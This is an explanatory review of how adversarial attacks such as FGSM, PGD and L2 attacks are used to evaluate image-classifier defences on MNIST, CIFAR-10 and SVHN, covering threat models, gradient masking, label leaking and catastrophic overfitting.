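# Evaluating adversarial defences against FGSM and L2-norm attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN: protocols and pitfalls

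## What is being measured when a defence is tested?

An image classifier assigns a picture one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. A defence is any change to a model, its training or its input processing that is meant to make adversarial examples harder to find.

Researchers who propose a defence usually support it by reporting accuracy on ordinary test images and on the same images after an attack. Two kinds of attack are common. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel value in a single step, while L2-norm attacks limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The images mostly come from three small datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

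### Images, classifiers and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels becomes a vector x with hw entries, one brightness value per pixel. A colour image has 3hw entries, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly rescale them to the range 0 to 1, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) does. All the numbers below use that scale.

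| Dataset | Content | Values per image | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey-scale | 28 × 28 = 784 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles in colour, ten classes | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | Digits from house numbers, in colour | 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 | 73,257 | 26,032 |

MNIST is the oldest and plainest of the three. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes digits written by Census Bureau employees and high-school students, scaled to a common size and centred on an empty background. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists exactly 1,000 test images for each of ten classes, six animals and four vehicles. For SVHN (Street View House Numbers), Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011) cropped digits from Google's street photographs, as they describe in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with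 Unsupervised Feature Learning*. The dataset also has 531,131 extra training digits, which are somewhat easier. Netzer and colleagues put human accuracy on the test digits at 98%. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists the cropped SVHN images with three colour channels, which is why each image has 3,072 values.

The classifiers in this literature are nearly always neural networks. For an input x, the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest number. During training, a loss function L(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the number the network gave to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 if that number was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was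 0.1.

Training computes how the loss would change with each weight of the network, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute how the loss would change with each pixel value. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$, a vector with 784 entries for an MNIST digit. A large positive entry means that brightening the pixel a little would raise the loss quickly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, also computes this gradient efficiently, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) built FGSM on it.

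The term "adversarial example" is a year older. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would give an image x a chosen wrong label l:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m .$$

Here f is the classifier, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. They could only solve the problem approximately, but for one small MNIST network with a test error of 1.64%, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, left the error at 0%, and noise of size 0.3 raised it to only 5%. So the direction of a change matters far more than its size, and a network can withstand heavy noise but still misclassify an image after a much smaller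 adversarial change.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not change its answer when every pixel moves by less than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image discards detail finer than that.

### The threat model

A claim that a defence is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which states the limits on an attacker's goal, knowledge and allowed changes. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that even researchers with no interest in security need a threat model, because without one no experiment could contradict their claim.

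An attack can be untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, or targeted, meaning it succeeds only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Targeted results also depend on how the tester picks the target. Carlini and Wagner reported results for three choices: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach, and the hardest.

Most tests of defences assume a white-box attack, which can use everything about the defended model, including its gradients. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, under which a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. They allow the defender to keep something like a cryptographic key secret, provided that the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. The defender may therefore hide random numbers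 drawn afresh for each prediction, but not the design of the defence.

The allowed changes are where norms come in. Write δ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered image and the original. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

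Two changes to an image of four grey pixels show how the L∞ and L2 norms differ. The first moves every pixel by 0.1 (δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)), so its L∞ norm is 0.1 and its L2 norm is √0.04 = 0.2. The second moves only one pixel, by 0.2 (δ = (0.2, 0, 0, 0)), so both norms are 0.2. An attacker with an L2 limit of 0.2 may use either change, but one with an L∞ limit of 0.1 may use only the first.

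That limit, the budget ε, is the largest perturbation an attack may use, measured in a stated norm and on a stated pixel scale. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, the average change of 0.058 per pixel over 784 pixels amounts to an L2 norm of about 1.6. Results hold only for the norm and budget used in the test. Carlini and colleagues point out that an adversarial example with an L∞ norm below 0.1 is worth knowing about but does not refute a claim of robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5.

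### Two measures of robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that it still classifies correctly after the attack, within the budget. The ideal version of the second quantity, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) defines for the L∞ norm, refers to every permitted change and not to any particular attack. For N test images it is

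$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \ \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Since δ = 0 is among the permitted changes, an image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure.

Carlini and colleagues give the two general measures from which most published figures derive. The first fixes a budget and asks for the worst loss within it, averaged over images:

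$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Replace the loss by 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and the expression becomes one minus the robust accuracy. The second measure fixes the outcome instead, and asks how far the nearest error lies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta:\, f(x+\delta)\neq y} \|\delta\|_p\Big].$$

Some papers report the median of these distances in place of the mean.

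*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two kinds, one for each measure. Fixed-budget attacks raise the loss as far as they can within a given ε. Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.

The distances carry more information than a single accuracy. Suppose five test images have their nearest errors at L2 distances of 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, where 0 means the model misclassifies the original image. Clean accuracy is then 80%. Robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.5 and 40% at ε = 1, where only two images have no error within that distance. The median distance is 0.9 and the mean is 0.92. If the largest distance were 7.0 instead of 2.0, the mean would more than double, to 1.92, but the median and these accuracies would not change. A defence can therefore look much better on mean distance because of a few images that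 were already hard to attack.

### Families of defence

Adversarial training, the best known family, trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this as a minimisation over the first formula above. An inner step searches for the perturbation with the highest loss, and an outer step adjusts the weights to lower that loss. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, and aims to make the label less sensitive to small changes in the input. Input-processing defences, such as feature squeezing, simplify the image before it reaches the network, for instance by reducing the number of brightness levels. Detectors are designed to identify adversarial inputs and leave them unlabelled. Randomised defences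 add randomness to the input or the model so that an attacker cannot know exactly which function will produce the prediction. Certified defences provide a proof, for at least some test images, that no change within a given budget can alter the prediction.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation, and no attack can check them all. Even if an attacker could only move each MNIST pixel value up or down by exactly ε, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, roughly 10²³⁶. A general shortcut is unlikely because computing this kind of robustness exactly is NP-hard, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An attack instead uses the gradient, or some other guide, to find a few candidates. If one of them fools the model, that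 image is certainly not robust. If none does, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it.

Testing with an attack can therefore overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. An attack that succeeds on 40% of the test images, counting those the model already gets wrong, shows that true robust accuracy is at most 60%. A better attack can only lower that figure. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack that finds an error at distance 1.3 shows only that the nearest error is at most 1.3 away.

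Defensive distillation is the standard cautionary example. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried. The 0.5% rate had measured only how well the defence resisted the earlier attacks. By mid-2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 defences that three papers had shown to be weaker than first reported.

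Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness, and the evidence is stronger the harder the tester searched. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and returns to the allowed region after each. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended at different places but with very similar losses. They took this as a sign that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Their inference is reasonable for gradient-based attacks on the networks they tried, but it may not hold for a defence that alters the gradients.

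A certificate bounds the true value from the opposite side from an attack. The margin $m_j(x) = z_y(x) - z_j(x)$ is the logit of the correct class y minus that of a wrong class j, so it is positive when the correct class has the higher logit. If every margin stays positive throughout the region the attacker may reach, no attack can succeed there, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out. Finding the exact lowest margin usually takes too much computation, so certified methods compute a guaranteed lower bound on it.

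One way to do so is interval bound propagation, which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes. It replaces each pixel value with a range and pushes the ranges through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes a − 2b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, its output must lie between 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Another way is to build the network so that its outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, called a Lipschitz constant. If a margin is 3 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of L2 distance, no change shorter than 1.5 can bring it to zero. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such networks, stresses that computing this guarantee takes only a single pass through the network.

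Because these calculations are conservative, an image without a certificate may still be robust. The share of test images that a method certifies is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and the share that the model still classifies correctly under attack is an upper bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses both bounds. If a method certifies 4,500 of 10,000 test images and the model classifies 6,000 correctly under attack, true robust accuracy lies between 45% and 60%, and the status of 1,500 images is unknown.

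Comparing the two figures also helps catch mistakes, since certified accuracy above accuracy under attack would mean that something is broken. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) makes this comparison using AutoAttack, a standard test consisting of a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and reports that accuracy under attack was higher than certified accuracy at every budget. Carlini and colleagues note, however, that a certificate covers only the images it was computed for and proves nothing about new ones.

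### Why researchers study small changes

Few real attackers would follow these rules. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Spammers create their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The norms also match human perception poorly. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

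Carlini and colleagues concede most of this and defend the practice on narrower grounds. Specifying a norm and a budget makes the test precise enough for two groups to run it on the same model. A model that fails is almost certainly weak against freer attackers too, since they could use the same small changes, although passing does not imply safety against them. They also argue that worst-case testing is useful even when there is no attacker, because random testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas a deliberate search for the worst case may find it directly.

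None of this answers the complaint of Gilmer and colleagues about papers that present a gain in robust accuracy as a gain in security, but it does make the small-change problem a sensible place to start. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field's progress, calls robustness to norm-bounded changes a "toy" problem that is still largely unsolved.

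## How does the fast gradient sign attack work, and what does surviving it show?

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. It needs only one gradient per image, so it takes very little compute. The strength of a good score as evidence of robustness depends on how well that gradient describes the loss across the whole region of allowed perturbations.

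### Deriving the attack

The attacker wants the perturbation δ with the highest loss among all those whose L∞ norm is at most ε. For a neural network this is a hard problem, so FGSM replaces the loss near the image x with a linear approximation:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) \approx L(x, y) + g \cdot \delta, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

The first term does not depend on δ, which leaves the attacker to maximise $g\cdot\delta = \sum_i g_i\delta_i$. The L∞ bound limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to ε, so the attacker can choose the change to each pixel without regard to the others. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. This gives

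$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad g\cdot\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i| .$$

A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the L∞ norm measures only the largest change to any pixel. Finally, the attacker clips any pixel value outside the range 0 to 1.

### A classifier with four pixels

A linear classifier computes a score z = w·x + b, here with w = (1, −2, 0.5, −1.5) and b = 0.25. It predicts class +1 if z is positive and −1 if z is negative. The image x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.6, 0.2) belongs to class +1, and its score is 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.45, so the classifier labels it correctly.

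If this is a logistic regression, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is the correct class. For this image the gradient of the loss is about −0.39w, so its signs are opposite to those of w. With ε = 0.1, FGSM adds δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The image becomes (0.7, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and its score falls by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5, to −0.05, so the classifier now gives the wrong answer. Of the 16 ways to move each of the four pixels up or down by 0.1, this is the only one that changes the label.

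FGSM is exact for logistic regression, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. The loss rises as yz falls, and yz is a linear function of the pixels, so FGSM finds the perturbation that lowers yz the most and therefore raises the loss the most. In the example, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.69 after the attack and the true value is 0.72, but this error doesn't affect the choice of δ. A logistic regression that survives FGSM at some ε is therefore robust at that ε. Few survive, though. The one that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to distinguish 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean images and 99% after FGSM at ε = 0.25.

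The same example shows why images are easy targets. If a linear classifier has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn. Each pixel changes by at most ε, but the effects add up across pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and for weights of similar magnitude they typically shift the score by only about εm√n. FGSM thus has about 28 times the effect of random noise on a 784-pixel MNIST digit, and about 55 times on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image. This fits the earlier finding of Szegedy and colleagues that networks withstand heavy noise but are fooled by much smaller adversarial changes. The argument assumes that the weights do not shrink as the number of inputs grows.

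Designers favour units that behave almost linearly because they make neural networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are therefore close enough to linear for an attack that needs little computation on a linear model to work on them too.

### The results of 2014

The first tests of FGSM were on undefended models. On MNIST at ε = 0.25, the attack gave a softmax classifier with a single linear layer an error rate of 99.9%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15%, though this ε applies to preprocessed images, not the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

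Next they trained a maxout network on a loss that gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version, regenerating the FGSM images as the network changed. This training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% for the original architecture and to an average of 0.78% for a larger one. A network trained instead with ±ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images.

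The FGSM-trained network's 17.9% error rate means that its robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is at most 82.1%. Finding out how much lower it is requires computing more than one gradient.

### Taking many small steps

PGD, in its L∞ form, repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point no more than ε away from it in any pixel.
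2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and clip to the range 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

In symbols, with Π for the return to the permitted region,

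$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

Testers often run PGD from several random starting points and count the image as a failure if any run fools the model. PGD is the same as FGSM when it takes a single step of size α = ε from the original image. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, taking 7 in training and up to 20 in testing.

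They trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and measured its accuracy on all 10,000 test images. "Random FGSM" in the table means a small random change followed by an FGSM step.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | Random FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
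| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples looks better than the PGD-trained one in the clean and FGSM columns, with a lead of 39 percentage points under FGSM, but it classifies no images correctly against 20 steps of PGD. The PGD-trained network has some real robustness, but FGSM still overstates its accuracy under attack by about 10 points. The gap is smaller on MNIST, where a PGD-trained network scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

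### Label leaking

The FGSM-trained network in the table correctly classifies 95.1% of attacked images but only 90.3% of clean ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so the 95.1% is not a robust accuracy. FGSM must be making some images easier for this network to classify.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already found this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and named it label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. In the four-pixel classifier, the perturbation fully identifies the class, because every image of class +1 receives the pattern −ε sign(w) and every image of class −1 receives the opposite pattern. A network that trains on many FGSM examples can learn to recognise such patterns and use them to predict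 the label.

They count a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it. In the FGSM-trained MNIST classifier of 2014, they found up to 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. That was too few to push accuracy under attack above clean accuracy, so nobody had noticed. The effect vanished when they used an attack that does not need the true label, or an iterative attack, whose output is presumably less predictable. They therefore advised against testing with FGSM in its original form and suggested using the model's predicted label instead of the true one.

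That removes the leak, but training on one-step attacks can still leave a network vulnerable to iterated ones. Kurakin and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on a one-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the model rates least likely, and so never uses the true label. With a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network classified 73.9% of images correctly under this attack, compared with 29.5% for an ordinary network. Under the iterated version of the same attack, the figures were 1.5% and 0.7%.

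### Gradient masking

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explains why. Training on single-step examples rewards a network for having a low loss at one point near each image. The network can achieve this as intended, by having a low loss everywhere within the perturbation budget, or by distorting the loss surface close to the image so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. Such distortion is an example of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples remain nearby.

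Suppose a pixel's value is 0.50. The loss rises slightly as the value increases to 0.51, then falls. As the value decreases below 0.49, the loss climbs steeply to a much higher peak. The gradient at 0.50 points upwards, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 brightens the pixel to 0.60, where the loss is low, and misses the higher peak on the other side. PGD with very small steps can stall at the small peak at 0.51 if it starts at 0.50. If an attack starts at 0.47, the gradient points towards the higher peak.

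Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect as the ratio of the loss reached by a single-step attack to the loss reached by a strong iterative attack. In one MNIST architecture the ratio was 17% after ordinary training and 0% after FGSM training, and in another it fell from 25% to 0%. Label leaking was not the cause, because they had used the predicted label in training. For an ImageNet network the ratio fell from 19% to 7%. The loss had not simply gone flat, because the gradients near the images had become larger on average.

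They then built an attack to get round the bump. It spends part of the budget on a random step before computing the gradient:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)\big),$$

where r is a vector of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. They usually set α = ε/2. On a perfectly linear loss this would be a bad trade. Wherever the random step went the wrong way, the second step would only return the pixel to its original value, so on average the attack would achieve half as much as FGSM. On networks trained with single-step attacks it usually did far better. One FGSM-trained MNIST network had an error rate of 4.3% under FGSM and 40.6% under the random-start version, and for two others the rate rose from 2.2% to 14.8% and from 3.7% to 17.1%. The exception was a network that randomly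 dropped some of its input pixels during training, for which the rates were 11.6% and 11.1%. On the ImageNet network the random start raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%, above the 58.3% of an attack that took two gradient steps. A random direction was a better first move than the network's own gradient.

Attacks made for other models exposed the same weakness. An adversarial example made for one network often fools another, so an attacker can create it using a substitute network, without access to the defended one. The MNIST network with a 3.7% error rate under white-box FGSM had a 29.3% error rate on FGSM examples made for a different network. A white-box attacker could have used those examples too, so when they cause more errors than a white-box attack, that attack isn't making full use of its access to the model. A smaller gap of the same kind appeared in 2014, when the FGSM-trained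 maxout network misclassified 17.9% of the FGSM examples made for it and 19.6% of those made for the undefended network.

Training on the random-start attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified more than 90% of images correctly under the random-start attack, but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which adds perturbations made for other, fixed networks, so the network being trained cannot weaken them by distorting its own loss surface. For one MNIST architecture, this method lowered the highest error rate over a set of borrowed attacks from 10.8% to 6.6%, but raised the error rate under white-box FGSM from 2.2% to 7.0%. Anyone testing with white-box FGSM alone would have concluded that the method made the network less robust. However, the method was meant for attackers without access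 to the model, and on ImageNet it gave no useful protection against iterative white-box attacks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

By 2018 most researchers had dismissed FGSM training. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) revived it by changing the random start. They drew the starting point uniformly from the whole permitted region and took a full-sized gradient step from there. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with steps of 10/255 reached 83.8% accuracy on clean images and 46.1% under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Training took 12 minutes. PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and reached 50.7% under the same attack.

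Small changes to this recipe made it fail. Starting from the original image gave 85.2% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD, and using too large a step, 16/255, gave 86.1% and 0.00%. Wong and colleagues found from the training curves that the failing networks were fairly robust at first, then lost all their robustness within a couple of passes through the training data (epochs). They called this catastrophic overfitting. The name can mislead, since accuracy under PGD collapses on the training images as well as on new ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to the weak attack rather than to the training data, and also reports it with a one-step version of a different attack.

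Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded the collapse in detail on a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. To see what had happened to the gradients, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

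$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x, y),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta, y)\big)\big].$$

This quantity, the gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the region and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. Before the drop, FGSM approximated PGD well, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% higher than under FGSM. Afterwards, the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same in fully trained networks.

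Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse even in a network with one layer and four filters, where they could trace it to a single filter that had turned into an edge detector and greatly amplified small noise. When they set that filter to zero, the gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their results also show how narrow the safe range of the random start is. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, averaged over five training runs. They trained and tested each network at the same ε. GradAlign, their own remedy, penalises low gradient alignment during training.

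| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% / 0.0% | 73.8% / 0.0% | 91.4% / 0.0% | 88.7% / 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% / 45.1% | 72.2% / 0.0% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 94.7% / 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.0% / 47.6% | 58.5% / 28.9% | 92.4% / 42.1% | 88.5% / 24.0% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.9% / 50.0% | 60.3% / 33.2% | 91.9% / 52.1% | 84.5% / 38.3% |

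Training with a random start works on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but fails completely on SVHN at the same budget. On CIFAR-10 it stops working between 9/255 and 10/255. Clean accuracy does not reveal the failure, since at both SVHN budgets the random-start networks that fail under PGD have the highest clean accuracy in the table. GradAlign prevented the collapse in all four settings, but training took about three times as long as plain FGSM training, and accuracy under attack stayed below that of ten-step PGD training throughout. Using more attack steps in training does not always prevent collapse. Two-step PGD training at 16/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 9.9% accuracy under the test attack, with a standard deviation of 14 points, because only some runs collapsed.

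Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it exposed the network to a wider variety of perturbations, since plain FGSM always moves a pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing each pixel's final change to exactly +ε or −ε. The network still reached 50.6% accuracy under PGD, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so this variety cannot be essential. They argued that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter in L2 norm, as if the FGSM step were about 7/255 instead of 8/255, because a linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. Plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.4%, practically the same as the 45.6% with a random start (both with training stopped early). *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that the random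 start lets a network recover after a collapse has begun. In support, its experiments dropped the random start and ran a few batches of PGD training whenever overfitting appeared. The two explanations are compatible, but the step-size experiment tests more directly whether randomness is necessary.

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, calls catastrophic overfitting a central obstacle, and *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that many of these methods can still suffer from it. *SORA* (2026) lists remedies including larger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from earlier perturbations.

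Researchers agree less about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) links the collapse to the loss of features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that triggers a particular response in a network. Here the FGSM perturbation becomes the trigger, which resembles the explanation of label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to a drift in the weights. These explanations describe different parts of the network and may all be partly right. Whatever the cause, the loss on FGSM examples falls during the collapse, so someone testing a defence could mistake the training curve for progress.

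### What FGSM is still good for

Low accuracy under FGSM is enough to show that a model is not robust. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean images to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, so no stronger attack was needed. FGSM took one gradient per image, whereas PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts would have taken up to 500.

A good result against FGSM is useful mainly for comparison with other attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats FGSM results as a possible sign of gradient masking, particularly when FGSM finds adversarial examples that multi-step attacks miss. PGD searches the same region using more gradients, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, something is wrong with the attack or the gradients. Other warning signs are higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean data, and an attack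 transferred from another model that beats a white-box attack. The absence of these signs does not show that a defence is robust, since some defences defeat standard PGD as well without being robust.

FGSM is also useful for training, where speed matters and a rough attack can be enough. Wong and colleagues checked this on MNIST with networks small enough for exact verification, which computes true robust accuracy instead of estimating it with an attack. At ε = 0.1, the network trained with random-start FGSM had a verified accuracy of 96.8%, and the PGD-trained one 96.7%. To guard against a sudden loss of robustness on CIFAR-10, they ran five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training when accuracy on that batch dropped sharply. For FGSM training that started from the original image, stopping early raised final accuracy under PGD from 0% to 38.9% but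 lowered clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.1%.

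## How do L2 attacks work, and how much does the choice of attack change the result?

An L2 budget limits the length of the whole perturbation, not the change to each pixel. An attacker can therefore concentrate most of the change on the few pixels that most affect the classifier's output, so the best single step differs from FGSM's.

### One step of length ε

The attacker again replaces the loss with its linear approximation and maximises g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at the image. Among all perturbations of L2 length ε, the one that points in the direction of g gives the largest value:

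$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 .$$

*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) gives this formula as the L2 form of FGSM, with clipping to keep the pixel values valid. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, whereas the L2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

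The four-pixel classifier from the FGSM example had weights (1, −2, 0.5, −1.5) and gave the image a score of 0.45. FGSM at ε = 0.1 changed the image by an L2 distance of 0.2 and lowered the score by 0.5. An L2 step of the same length changes the pixels by about (−0.07, 0.15, −0.04, 0.11) and lowers the score by 0.2 × 2.74 = 0.55, where 2.74 is the L2 length of the weight vector. This step exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.1 because two pixels change by more than 0.1. The decision boundary is an L2 distance of 0.45 / 2.74 = 0.164 from the image, so no shorter change can alter the label.

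### PGD with an L2 budget

One gradient step is rarely enough to attack a neural network, so PGD takes many steps under L2, as it does under L∞. Each step moves a distance α in the direction of the current gradient. If the total perturbation δ is then longer than ε, the attack multiplies every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. With a budget of 0.5, for instance, a perturbation of length 0.6 shrinks to five sixths of its size in every pixel. The L∞ version adjusts only the pixels whose change exceeds ε.

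The best step size depends on the norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, tried six step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on several models. On average ε/4 worked best for L2 and ε/10 for L∞.

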